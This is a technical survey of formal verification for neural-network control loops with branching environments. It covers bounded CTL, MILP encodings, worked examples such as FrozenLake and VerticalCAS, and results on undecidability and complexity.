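# Verifying Neural-Network Control Systems Against Branching-Time Specifications over Real-Valued States

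## Neural controllers in a loop and specifications about possible futures

Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system should do. It covers every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Engineers have long applied verification to circuits and software, and researchers now apply it to control systems in which a trained neural network computes the actions. This network, called a neural controller, takes the system's current state (such as an aircraft's climb rate and its height relative to another aircraft) and returns an action, such as an instruction to climb. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain why proofs about learned robot controllers are desirable: the networks are hard to interpret, they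 generalise poorly to conditions unlike their training, and small adversarial changes to an input can disrupt their behaviour.

These systems are difficult to verify for two reasons. Their states are lists of real numbers, so no procedure can check them one at a time. The environment may also respond to the same action in more than one way, so a single starting state can lead to many possible futures.

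### ReLU networks and the closed loop

Most of the work concerns feed-forward ReLU networks, in which data passes through the layers in one direction. Each layer computes z = Wx + b from the previous layer's output vector x, where training has fixed the matrix W and the vector b. A hidden layer then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each entry of z.

A ReLU has two linear pieces, since it returns zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. Once the piece that applies at every unit is fixed, the whole network reduces to one linear formula (with a constant term). The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions with a single linear formula on each. For example, the two-unit network f(a) = ReLU(a + 2) − ReLU(a − 2) − 2 clips its input to the range from −2 to 2. Below −2, both units return zero and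 the output is −2. Between −2 and 2, only the first unit is active and the output is a. Above 2, both are active and the output is 2. A network with n units can have as many as 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, which causes much of the computational difficulty.

A controller is a function from states to actions. What happens over time also depends on the environment, meaning everything the controller acts on. In state s the controller computes the action f(s), the environment moves to a new state s′ = t(s, f(s)), and s′ becomes the controller's next input. This is called a closed loop. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) gave a formal model of such loops and tried it on a pendulum that a network has to hold upright. The state consists of the pendulum's angle, zero when vertical, and its angular velocity. The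 action is a torque, which the environment clips to between −2 and 2, as the small network above does. The pendulum's motion involves a sine, which is not piecewise linear, so they trained further ReLU networks to approximate the non-linear parts.

Earlier verification tools analysed the network alone, in open loop, and could determine whether any input in one set produces an output in another. That doesn't settle how the network behaves in a loop with the system it controls, as one of the pendulum experiments shows. The pendulum starts at most π/64 (about 0.049 radians) to the right of vertical, possibly moving further right, and the verifier has to determine whether the angle can still be π/100 (about 0.031) or more after n steps. For n = 2, it returned a run that starts at angle 0.049 with velocity 0.115. The network applies a torque of −1.54 and then one of −0.93. Both push the pendulum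 back towards the vertical, so someone checking outputs one at a time would probably pass both, but the angle after the second step is still 0.037. Two steps were too few for the controller to bring the angle below π/100, and given enough steps the verifier found no such run. A network can also have a bad output for a state that the loop never reaches.

The same gap matters in aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft, and its designers proposed compressing its very large lookup table into neural networks. Much research on network verification has focused on these networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most of it examined open-loop properties, although only a closed-loop analysis can address whether the system avoids collisions. In their own closed-loop analysis,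 they found the compressed system unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight.

### One state, many futures

The pendulum model is deterministic. Each state and action lead to exactly one next state, so each starting state has exactly one future. Few real environments are deterministic. A pilot who receives an instruction to climb may pull up gently or hard. In FrozenLake, a small grid game for training and testing controllers, a player who tries to walk in one direction may slip to the left or right of it. *Computation Tree Logic* (Clouston, 2025) lists the usual reasons why a system branches: interaction with users or an environment, randomness, and parallel processes that run in an unpredictable order. Limited observation also causes branching, because if the controller's input leaves out part of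 what determines the next state, the same input can lead to several outcomes.

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) models all this by letting t return a finite set of possible next states. Following every possibility from a starting state gives a tree, and each route through the tree is a path. If the branching factor is b, meaning the environment can respond in up to b ways at each step, there are up to bᵏ paths of k steps. With three possible responses at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 paths from a single starting state, and there are usually infinitely many starting states.

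Non-determinism in this sense carries no probabilities. The model records that the player can slip left, but not how often. A proof that covers the whole tree therefore holds whatever the probabilities are, but one very improbable path is enough to refute a claim about all paths. This strictness is probably desirable for a collision avoidance system, provided the modeller has not included physically impossible responses, but it may not suit other applications.

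### Every path, or some path from everywhere

Once the future branches, there are two quite different sorts of thing to ask of it. Compare these requirements on an aircraft controller:

- Every path stays safe.
- From every reachable state, some path still leads to recovery.

The first requires every state on each path to be safe, and each path can be checked separately. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard language for such requirements. It has operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", and a system satisfies an LTL formula when all its paths do. Signal temporal logic, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes as an extension of LTL to real-valued signals, is also linear-time, because its formulas are evaluated on one path at a time.

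The second requirement concerns the tree. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express it because CTL places a path quantifier, A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path"), in front of each temporal operator. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the first requirement is AG safe and the second is AG EF recovered. This second formula means that from every step of every path, the aircraft recovers on at least one continuation. The aircraft may still never recover, because it may not follow such a continuation. The formula for eventual recovery on all paths is AF recovered.

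No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF recovered, the property that recovery is always possible. Mike Gordon, a Cambridge computer scientist, gives a short proof in his lecture slides, crediting a textbook by Huth and Ryan. The proof works with two small systems. The first has two states, "descending" and "recovered". From "descending" it can either stay there or move to "recovered", where it remains forever. The second has only the state "descending" and stays in it forever, so it can never recover. Suppose some LTL formula were equivalent to AG EF recovered. The first system would satisfy it, so the formula would be true of every path of that system, including the one that descends forever. That is the second system's only path, so the second system would also satisfy the formula, which contradicts the fact that it can never recover. The proof works because an LTL formula is evaluated on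 each path separately and cannot depend on transitions that the path does not take.

Even two systems with the same paths can differ in this way. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, uses a textbook example of two vending machines. One takes a coin and then unpredictably delivers soda or beer. The other takes a coin, unpredictably blocks one of its two selection buttons, and delivers the remaining drink. An observer who saw only payments and drinks would record the same sequences from both. Yet in the first machine both drinks remain possible until delivery, while in the second one drink becomes impossible as soon as its button is blocked. Unlike LTL, CTL can distinguish the machines, provided it can refer to the moment after the button is blocked.

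CTL and LTL can each express properties that the other cannot. Gordon gives an example that LTL can express and CTL cannot, which is that every path has a point after which p holds for the rest of that path. The obvious CTL candidate, AF AG p, is stronger because it requires every path to reach a state from which p holds on all continuations. CTL is attractive for control problems because it can express whether a system can still recover, which engineers want to know.

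The quantifier E is easy to misread, however. The controller is a fixed function, so all branching in these systems comes from the environment. "Some path leads to recovery" therefore means that recovery happens if the pilot, the ice or the wind responds in the right way, not that the controller can bring about recovery whatever the environment does. A designer who wants that guarantee from the fixed controller needs AF, or a bounded form of it with a deadline.

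### What a verifier returns

A verifier takes a model of the system and a specification. Ideally, it either confirms that the specification holds from every initial state or returns a counterexample, which consists of an initial state from which the specification fails and evidence of the failure. The form of this evidence depends on the quantifier in the specification.

One path is enough to refute AG safe. The engineer receives a starting state and a finite list of actions and states ending in an unsafe state, and can replay the path in a simulator. The two-step pendulum run above is such a counterexample to the claim that the angle is always below π/100 after two steps.

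Showing that an "on some path" claim fails takes more evidence. Suppose the specification requires that some path lead to recovery within four steps, and that it fails at a state s. The evidence has to include every four-step path from s, because one path without recovery doesn't rule out recovery on another. With three possible responses at each step, there are 81 such paths and up to 120 future states. Evidence against an AG EF claim combines a path from an initial state to some bad state with a full tree below that state in which no path recovers. Without a step limit the tree is infinite, and a verifier needs some finite argument to cover it. One path is enough to show that an E claim is true at a given state, while showing that an A claim is true requires the whole tree.

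A verification method is sound if its reports of "satisfied" are always correct. It is complete if it reaches a definite answer for every problem within its scope. Falsification searches for violations by simulation or optimisation. It is useful for finding bugs but cannot certify their absence, so Manganaris and colleagues class it among the methods with weaker guarantees.

Many verifiers for closed loops are sound but incomplete because they over-approximate. They replace the exact set of states that the loop can reach with a larger set of simpler shape, such as a box. If the box contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe. If the box overlaps the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the loop may never reach the states in the overlap. For "on some path" (E) claims, treating a recovered state in the box as proof of a recovery path would be unsound, because the loop may never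 reach that state either. Over-approximation therefore suits claims about all paths, but methods for full branching-time logic need either exact computation or a second, inner approximation for the E claims.

A procedure can also be incomplete because it may never finish. To verify safety over an unlimited number of steps, Akintunde and colleagues proposed in 2018 to compute the set of states reachable within n steps, increasing n until the set stops growing. If it stops growing, the answer is definitive. The set may keep growing forever, so they describe the procedure as sound but incomplete.

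### Linear constraints with yes/no variables

The exact methods use mixed-integer linear programs. A linear program is a list of linear constraints on real-valued variables, such as 2x + y ≤ 5, normally with a linear quantity to maximise or minimise. In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), some of the variables must be whole numbers. Here they are mostly restricted to 0 and 1, so each one represents the answer to a yes/no question. Verification only involves checking whether the program is feasible, that is, whether any assignment of values satisfies all the constraints, so it doesn't need a quantity to maximise or minimise.

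A yes/no variable can encode the two cases of a ReLU. If the variable is yes, the unit's input is at least zero and its output equals its input; if no, the input is at most zero and the output is zero. Each case consists of linear constraints, so a MILP can represent the network exactly. More yes/no variables can select among the environment's possible responses. To check a specification, the verifier collects constraints for the initial states, for the controller and environment at each step, and for a violation of the specification, then passes them to a general-purpose solver. Any solution is a counterexample with specific states and actions. If the program is infeasible, the specification holds.

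For one step of the pendulum, the program that Akintunde and colleagues generated in 2018 had 1,214 constraints on 975 variables, 246 of them yes/no, and the commercial solver Gurobi solved it in about 50 milliseconds. Each additional step added about the same number of constraints and variables, but solving time grew much faster. In the experiment with the target angles, one step took 0.06 seconds and eight steps took between 77 and 150 seconds, depending on the target.

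"Exact" refers to the model. In the pendulum study, the environment was itself a trained approximation, and its errors matter more as the number of steps grows. Solvers also round real numbers, which could in principle produce a wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge both problems and report that rounding caused no trouble in their experiments. I think the approximated environment is the greater concern, because a proof about it applies to the real pendulum only if someone bounds the difference between the two.

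### From deterministic to branching loops

The 2018 model was deterministic, and its specifications concerned reachability, meaning whether the loop can reach a given set of states, or perform a given action, after n steps. The group at Imperial College London released the method as a tool called NSVerify and extended it the following year to recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues allowed several possible next states and adopted bounded CTL, a version of CTL that limits the number of steps for every temporal operator. They presented the result as the first sound and complete framework for closed-loop neural systems with branching futures. It requires more computation than incomplete methods but avoids false alarms and missed violations. Work on linear-time specifications has also continued, for instance in *LTL Verification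 of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025).

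## The system model and the bounded branching-time logic

Akintunde and colleagues introduced a framework for branching futures in 2020, consisting of a model of the closed loop and a specification language. A 2022 journal version gives fuller definitions. Both the model and the language are restrictive, mainly because the verifier has to turn the system and the specification into a finite list of linear constraints.

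### The controller, the environment and the initial states

A state is a list of m real numbers and an action is a list of n real numbers, so the set of states S is a subset of ℝᵐ and the set of actions is a subset of ℝⁿ. The model has three parts:

- The controller f maps each state to one action. It is a ReLU network or a piecewise-linear combination of several ReLU networks.
- The environment t returns at most b possible next states for each state and action, where the branching factor b can be any fixed whole number.
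- The initial states form a set I that linear constraints on real and integer variables can describe. The set must be closed, meaning that it contains all its boundary points. The interval from 0 to 1 qualifies if it includes both 0 and 1.

A state s′ is a successor of s if it belongs to t(s, f(s)), and a path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state is a successor of the one before. Specifications refer to the graph whose nodes are the states reachable from I and whose edges lead from each state to its successors. Actions do not appear in this graph because the controller is fixed.

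A controller may combine several networks. VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises a pilot how fast to climb or descend, has nine possible advisories and a separate network for each. The controller picks the network for the advisory it issued a second earlier and gives that network the intruder's relative height, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time left until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. The network scores all nine advisories, and the controller issues the one with the highest score. Choosing a network and choosing the highest score are both piecewise-linear operations, so the combined controller is piecewise linear too.

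The controller has no memory, so its action depends only on the current state. The only past information VerticalCAS needs is its previous advisory, which Akintunde and colleagues make the fourth component of the state. A modeller can do the same with any memory that fits into a fixed number of state variables. Later models represent memory directly. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, each agent updates a hidden state at every step, and an observation function determines what it perceives of the environment. The 2020 model has no observation function, so its controller formally receives the whole state. The modeller represents hidden influences as additional possible next states.

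### What the assumptions exclude

The environment, like the controller, must be piecewise linear. This rules out the sine in the pendulum's motion, products of two state variables, and networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. It still allows some dynamics that look non-linear. In VerticalCAS, for example, the intruder's relative height h changes in one time step Δ to h − vΔ − ½aΔ², where v is the aircraft's climb rate and a the pilot's acceleration. Because Δ is always one second, the new height is linear in h, v and a despite the squared term. Akintunde and colleagues note that piecewise-linear functions can approximate a wide class of non-linear environments as closely as desired. A closer approximation generally needs more pieces.

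The limit b rules out disturbances that vary continuously, such as a gust of any strength up to some maximum. In VerticalCAS, for example, a pilot who receives the advisory "do not descend" may accelerate at any rate between g/4 and g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Akintunde and colleagues allow only three values, g/4, 7g/24 and g/3, so b = 3. Checking the two extreme values doesn't cover the accelerations between them, because an intermediate acceleration leads to a slightly different height and climb rate, and the network may respond to these with a different advisory. A proof therefore covers only pilots who always choose one of the three values, and a modeller who wants to cover more values has to raise b.

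Other models drop this limit. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* requires only that finitely many linear inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", describe the possible next states, so those states can fill a whole region. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a neural feedback system with a set of admissible perturbations in ℝⁿ, which may also be a continuous region. The first paper uses linear-time logic, and the second specifies a goal set and a set of unsafe states for each step, so neither has path quantifiers that a designer can nest. Finite branching helps most with nested quantifiers because it lets a verifier cover "all successors" by listing them.

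For that purpose the verifier treats the environment as exactly b piecewise-linear functions t₁, …, t_b, each giving one possible next state. If a state has fewer than b successors, the simplest remedy is to repeat one, which doesn't change the truth of any formula. Akintunde and colleagues instead add dummy successors, mark them as invalid, and require every basic statement in the specification to hold at a valid state. As printed, this construction wrongly makes an "on all paths" requirement fail wherever a dummy is among the successors. Repeating a successor avoids this problem, so the method as a whole still works.

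Time also advances in discrete steps, and the model contains nothing between them. A VerticalCAS proof concerns the aircraft's position once per second.

### A one-dimensional example

A system with a single state variable x is small enough to work out by hand. It starts anywhere in the interval [0, 1]. The controller's action is −ReLU(x), which cancels a positive x and does nothing when x is negative. The environment adds this action to x, together with a disturbance d that is either −0.5 or +0.5, so that

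next state = x − ReLU(x) + d.

The branching factor is 2. If x is zero or positive, then ReLU(x) = x and the next state is simply d. If x is negative, the next state is x + d. The first two steps look like this, with d = +0.5 on the upper branch each time:

```
Start             Step 1            Step 2

                                 ┌──  0.5
                  ┌──  0.5  ─────┤
                  │              └── −0.5
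x in [0, 1]  ─────┤
                  │              ┌──  0
                  └── −0.5  ─────┤
                                 └── −1
```

There are infinitely many starting states, but the controller cancels the starting value in the first step, so they all lead to the same tree. The controller does not correct negative states, so if the disturbance is −0.5 at every step, the state after k steps is −0.5k.

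### Formulas with a step limit

Bounded CTL builds its formulas from atoms, which are linear inequalities on the components of the state. An atom has the form

c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ < c  or  c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ > c,

where x₁, …, xₘ are the components and the remaining symbols are fixed real numbers. One can join formulas with "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and put AXᵏ or EXᵏ in front of a formula, where k is a number of steps. The rules for when a formula holds at a state s are short:

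- An atom holds at s if the components of s satisfy the inequality.
- φ ∧ ψ holds at s if both parts do, and φ ∨ ψ holds if at least one does.
- AXᵏφ holds at s if, on every path from s, φ holds after k steps.
- EXᵏφ holds at s if, on at least one path from s, φ holds after k steps.

In the one-dimensional example, AX¹(x > −0.75) holds because both states at step 1 (0.5 and −0.5) are above −0.75. AX²(x > −0.75) fails because one path reaches −1 at step 2. EX²(x > 0.25) holds because another path reaches 0.5 at step 2.

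(The journal article numbers the states of a path from 1, so its formal rule, read literally, would make AX¹ refer to the present state. Its explanation of AXᵏ in words and its encodings both count k moves from the present state, which is clearly the intended meaning.)

AXᵏ is the same as AX¹ applied k times, and likewise for EXᵏ. The two operators can alternate, and then their order matters. In the example, EX¹AX¹(x > −0.75) holds because the environment can move to 0.5, from which both successors are above −0.75. EX²(x > 0.25) also holds, but AX¹EX¹(x > 0.25) fails because neither successor of −0.5 is above 0.25.

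Akintunde and colleagues define the more familiar temporal operators as abbreviations:

| Formula | Meaning | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| AGᵏφ | on all paths, φ holds at every step from 1 to k | AX¹φ ∧ … ∧ AXᵏφ |
| EFᵏφ | on some path, φ holds at one or more of steps 1 to k | EX¹φ ∨ … ∨ EXᵏφ |
| EGᵏφ | on some path, φ holds at every step from 1 to k | EX¹φ for k = 1; otherwise EX¹(φ ∧ EGᵏ⁻¹φ) |
| AFᵏφ | on all paths, φ holds at one or more of steps 1 to k | AX¹φ for k = 1; otherwise AX¹(φ ∨ AFᵏ⁻¹φ) |
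| E(φ Uᵏ ψ) | on some path, ψ holds within k steps and φ holds until then | ψ ∨ (φ ∧ EX¹ψ) for k = 1; otherwise ψ ∨ (φ ∧ EX¹E(φ Uᵏ⁻¹ ψ)) |

A(φ Uᵏ ψ) has the same definition as the last row with A in place of E.

EGᵏ and AFᵏ need nested definitions, whereas AGᵏ and EFᵏ are plain lists. For EGᵏ, nesting ensures that the same path is used at every step. Let "band" mean that x lies strictly between −0.75 and −0.25. In the example, EX¹ band holds because x can be −0.5 at step 1, and EX² band holds because x can go from 0.5 to −0.5 at step 2 on a different path. A path that is in the band at step 1 continues to 0 or −1, so no path stays in the band for both steps and EG² band fails.

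For AFᵏ, let "outside" mean that x is below −0.75 or above −0.25. Every path is outside at step 1 or step 2, so AF² outside holds. But some paths are outside only at step 1 and others only at step 2, so neither AX¹ outside nor AX² outside holds. Joining AX formulas with "or" would require all paths to be outside at the same step.

The first four operators in the table leave out the present state. In standard CTL, "always" and "eventually" include it, as the bounded until does here. In the example, AGᵏ(x < 0.75) therefore holds for every k even though the system may start at 0.9, because no state after the start exceeds 0.5. To cover the start as well, the designer has to write x < 0.75 ∧ AGᵏ(x < 0.75).

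Akintunde and colleagues took the idea of step limits on CTL operators from Real-Time Computation Tree Logic, which Emerson, Mok and colleagues proposed in *Quantitative temporal reasoning* (1992) for programs that have to meet deadlines. NuSMV, a model checker for finite-state systems, supports the same logic. According to NuSMV's *Real Time CTL Specifications and Computations*, each transition counts as one unit of time, and the user gives a minimum and maximum number of transitions. Bounded CTL can also express such a range. For example, EX³φ ∨ EX⁴φ ∨ EX⁵φ means that φ holds on some path between three and five steps from now. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) also uses a bounded fragment of CTL, for systems in which the number of agents varies.

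Because of the limit, a proof of AG¹⁰ safe does not establish that the system is safe at step 11. Akintunde and colleagues accept this partly because faults often appear within a few steps of the start, and partly because the verification problem is undecidable without a limit.

### All initial states, and no negation

A system satisfies a specification if the specification holds at every initial state. Every formula, including those that begin with E, therefore has an implicit "for all initial states" in front of it. If a system satisfies EX²(x > 0.25), each initial state has a suitable path, but the environment may have to respond differently for different initial states.

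A system can therefore fail to satisfy both a formula and its opposite. The one-dimensional system satisfies neither x > 0.5, because it may start at 0.2, nor x < 0.5, because it may start at 0.8. A "not satisfied" verdict means that at least one initial state violates the formula, though other initial states may satisfy it.

The language has no symbol for "not" and hardly needs one, because each operator has a dual that replaces it when a negation moves inwards. The negation of AXᵏφ is EXᵏ of the negation of φ, and vice versa. "And" and "or" swap in the same way, as do AGᵏ and EFᵏ, and AFᵏ and EGᵏ. In the band example, AF² outside holds because EG² band fails. One can push a negation through a whole formula to the atoms, where it reverses the inequality. For instance, the negation of AG²(x > −0.75) is EF²(x ≤ −0.75), which the path to −1 makes true.

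This last step turns a strict inequality into a non-strict one, a form the language does not include. The verifier relies on this change because it searches for a state that satisfies the negated specification, and MILP solvers accept only non-strict inequalities. The atoms of the original specification therefore have to be strict.

A designer who wants to require e ≥ c, for a linear expression e, has to approximate. In the conference paper, Akintunde and colleagues suggest e > c − ε for a small positive ε, and say this loses completeness. The replacement is also slightly weaker than e ≥ c, so proving it doesn't exclude values of e just below c. Where that matters, verifying e > c is safer because it implies e ≥ c, although a system that reaches c exactly will fail the check. For physical quantities, the difference is usually far smaller than the errors in the model.

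### FrozenLake

The grid game FrozenLake illustrates both the model and the logic. In the original version, described in Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, the player has to cross a frozen lake to a goal without falling into a hole. By default, the player moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3 and slips to either side with probability 1/3 each. The game ends when the player falls into a hole or reaches the goal.

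Akintunde and colleagues use a three-by-three grid with tiles numbered 1 to 9 row by row. The player starts at tile 1, the goal is tile 9, and tiles 3 and 7 are holes. A state is a list of nine numbers with a 1 at the player's position and 0 everywhere else. An action is a list of four numbers with a 1 for the chosen direction (left, down, right or up). The environment returns the results of three moves, one in the chosen direction and one to each side of it, without their probabilities, so b = 3.

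Let "safe" stand for x₃ < 0.1 ∧ x₇ < 0.1. Since each component is either 0 or 1, this means that the player is on neither hole. The thresholds are there because strict inequalities cannot express x₃ = 0. Let "goal" stand for x₉ > 0.9. The two specifications are:

- Safe for k steps: AX¹ safe ∧ … ∧ AXᵏ safe, which is AGᵏ safe.
- Safe and successful: AX¹ safe ∧ … ∧ AXᵏ⁻¹ safe ∧ AXᵏ goal.

The second requires every path to avoid the holes for k − 1 steps and to be at the goal at step k.

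To illustrate the model, Akintunde and colleagues give a sample controller by listing its action on each tile that the player can reach. If a move off the edge of the grid leaves the player in place, the system behaves as follows:

| Tile | Action | Possible next tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | down | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | left | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 | up | 1, 4, 5 |
| 5 | right | 2, 6, 8 |
| 6 | down | 5, 6, 9 |
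| 8 | right | 5, 8, 9 |
| 9 (goal) | down | 8, 9 |

Neither hole is among the next tiles, so AGᵏ safe holds for every k. The slips explain some actions that look odd. On tile 2, for example, the controller walks left, back towards the start, because the hole is to the right and a player who walks left can slip only up or down. Walking down, the direct way towards the goal, would risk a slip to the right, into the hole.

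The "safe and successful" formula fails for every k because the player on tile 1 may slip left into the edge of the grid and stay there, and this can happen at every step. The formula would fail under any other controller too, since each of the four actions on tile 1 has a possible outcome that pushes the player against the left or top edge. With Gymnasium's default probabilities, the sample controller would leave the player on tile 1 for ten steps in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts, but one such path is enough to refute the formula.

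EX⁴ goal holds because the player can go from tile 1 through tiles 2, 5 and 6 to the goal. From every tile in the table, at least one path reaches the goal in at most four steps, so AGᵏ EF⁴ goal holds for every k. This formula is a bounded version of the requirement that recovery always remains possible, and it holds even though the player is not guaranteed to reach the goal within any fixed number of steps.

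Akintunde and colleagues also trained a network to play the game, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no reward otherwise. For limits of up to ten steps, they proved that the network always avoids the holes, and they found that it cannot guarantee being at the goal after a given number of steps. Training maximised the chance of reaching the goal, but the slips on tile 1 make the certainty required by the specification impossible, so the second result is not evidence of poor training.

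The "safe and successful" formula also requires the player to be on tile 9 at exactly step k, and a player who arrives early may slip off again, as the last row of the table shows. Training episodes ended at the goal, so the network never learned what to do there, but paths in the verification model continue past it. The formula A(safe Uᵏ goal) would allow an early arrival regardless of what happens afterwards, which is closer to the rules of the game, but it would still fail because of the slips on tile 1.

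## What can be decided, and at what cost

Without step limits, the verification problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every system and every specification. Akintunde and colleagues proved this for a very simple case, with a deterministic environment, a single initial state and the specification AF α, which requires the system to eventually reach a state satisfying the linear inequality α. Step limits make the problem decidable, but its difficulty then depends on how the specification uses A and E.

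### A closed loop that simulates a computer

The proof starts from Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of control states, a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, and a head over one of the cells. A table of rules gives the symbol to write, whether to move the head one cell left or right, and the next control state, based on the current control state and the symbol under the head. The halting problem asks whether a given machine with a given input ever enters its halting state. A classic result is that no algorithm can answer this for all machines.

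Akintunde and colleagues turn any Turing machine into a closed loop that simulates it. A verifier that could decide AF α for every closed loop could therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

The machines in the proof use only the symbols 0, 1 and 2, where 0 is a blank. Each state of the closed loop consists of four numbers:

- q is the number of the control state.
- σ is the symbol under the head.
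- L is a decimal fraction whose digits are the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first.
- R is a decimal fraction whose digits are the symbols to the right of the head, nearest first.

Suppose the tape reads 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1 and the head is on the third cell. Then L = 0.12, σ = 2 and R = 0.201. The blank cells further right only add zeros to the end of R, so one number can represent an endless tape.

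Now suppose the rule is to write 1 and move right. The new 1 becomes the nearest symbol on the left, so L changes to (L + 1)/10 = 0.112. On the right, 10R = 2.01. Its whole-number part, 2, is the new symbol under the head, and the remainder, 0.01, is the new R. The tape now reads 2, 1, 1, 2, 0, 1, with the head on the fourth cell. For a move to the left, L and R swap roles.

The loop starts in the state that encodes the machine's input. The halting state has the highest number, so α can be the condition that q is greater than the second-highest number. Because the system has a single path, AF α holds exactly when the machine halts.

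The environment can simulate the machine while the controller returns a constant, or the controller can compute the whole next state while the environment copies it. The problem therefore remains undecidable when one of them is restricted to linear functions but the other can still be piecewise linear.

### How a continuous network reads a digit

To find the leading digit of R, the loop has to round x = 10R down to a whole number. Rounding down jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, whereas a ReLU network computes a continuous function and cannot jump. The network only has to be right for values of x that occur, however, and the restriction to the digits 0, 1 and 2 leaves gaps between them. If the leading digit is 0, x is at most 0.222…. If it is 1, x lies between 1 and 1.222…, and if it is 2, x is at least 2. The network's output can rise gradually inside the gaps. For instance, a network with two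 hidden layers can compute

2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 1)) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 4)).

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 1/3 to 2/3, and from 1 to 2 as x goes from 4/3 to 5/3. It is constant everywhere else, so it returns the correct digit for every x that can occur. If all ten digits were allowed, a long row of nines could bring x arbitrarily close to 1 while the leading digit was still 0, and no continuous function could return 0 for all such x and 1 at x = 1.

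A network can look up the rule using the same idea, because control states and symbols are whole numbers. For example, it can test whether q = 3 by computing ReLU(1 − ReLU(q − 3) − ReLU(3 − q)), which is 1 if q = 3 and 0 at every other whole number.

### Small networks are enough

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) gives a second proof that needs no decimal fractions. The proof simulates a two-counter machine, a program whose only data are two whole-number counters. Its instructions add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 unless the counter is zero, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The halting problem is undecidable for these machines too.

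The loop's state consists of the current line number and the two counters, so the network has three inputs and three outputs. It contains one block for each instruction. The block for the current line carries out its instruction while the others return their inputs unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the surplus copies of the inputs. Subtracting 1 from a counter c is especially easy because ReLU(c − 1) stops at zero.

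The resulting network has whole-number weights and six hidden layers, however long the program is. Schilling and Zimmermann also describe a version with one wide hidden layer, which needs seven passes through the loop per instruction. Shallow networks and simple weights therefore don't avoid undecidability, and neither does a very small state. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) recall in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* that piecewise-linear maps on two real variables can already simulate Turing machines. The one-variable case was still open when they wrote.

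### What undecidability leaves open

Both proofs require unlimited steps and a state that can hold unlimited information. The Turing machine proof stores arbitrarily many digits in a number between 0 and 1, and the counter proof stores arbitrarily large whole numbers. Real controllers store neither, and a standard double-precision number holds only about 16 significant decimal digits, so the simulated tape would soon lose its contents.

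With fixed precision and bounded variables, the loop has finitely many states. A verifier could in principle check them all, but there are far too many, since just three double-precision numbers have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations. Bazille and colleagues studied reachability for piecewise-linear maps whose results are truncated to a fixed precision at every step. This problem is decidable, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

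Undecidability means that no algorithm works for every system, but a particular system may still be easy to verify. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, every initial state is at most 1 and the next state never exceeds 0.5, so x stays at or below 1 forever. The set of all x up to 1 is called an inductive invariant because it contains every initial state and no step leaves it. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* uses such sets to prove some specifications without a step limit.

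A verifier can find any reachable unsafe state by checking one step, then two, and so on, since each check is a bounded problem, but the search may never end if the system is safe. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability is semi-decidable in this sense for a class of environments that includes piecewise-linear ones. Any sound verifier for safety over an unlimited number of steps must therefore fail to confirm some safe systems.

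### Measuring the cost of bounded verification

With step limits in place, the remaining question is how the computation needed for verification grows with the length of the input, which includes the system and the formula. Akintunde and colleagues count a limit of k steps as k symbols. If they counted only the digits of k, a limit of 1,000 would have length four, and even listing the states of one path would take time exponential in that length.

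Three complexity classes matter here, each defined by certificates (evidence that an algorithm can check) or by memory use. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

| Class | What it contains | Result for neural control loops |
|---|---|---|
| coNP | problems where a certificate of polynomial length can confirm every "no", with a check in polynomial time | bounded safety is coNP-complete |
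| PSPACE | problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, perhaps in exponential time | bounded CTL is PSPACE-hard |
| coNEXPTIME | problems where a certificate of exponential length can confirm every "no", with a check in exponential time | bounded CTL is in coNEXPTIME |

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into that problem, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Each class in the table contains the one above it. All these results concern the worst case, so a solver may be much faster on a particular system.

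### Bounded safety

A single path can refute AGᵏ safe, so the certificate can consist of an initial state and the environment's choice at each of up to k steps. Checking it only requires running the loop. But the initial state consists of real numbers, which might need infinitely many digits to write down.

For any violating path, we can record which linear piece of each ReLU and of the environment applies at every step. With these pieces fixed, the requirement that the path start in an allowed state and end in an unsafe one becomes a system of linear inequalities. If such a system has a solution, it has one made of short fractions, provided its coefficients are short. The coefficients could grow long because following a path for t steps multiplies t matrices, but Bazille and colleagues show, for deterministic piecewise-linear maps, that the number of digits grows only in proportion to t.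 Every violation therefore has a short certificate, which puts bounded safety in coNP.

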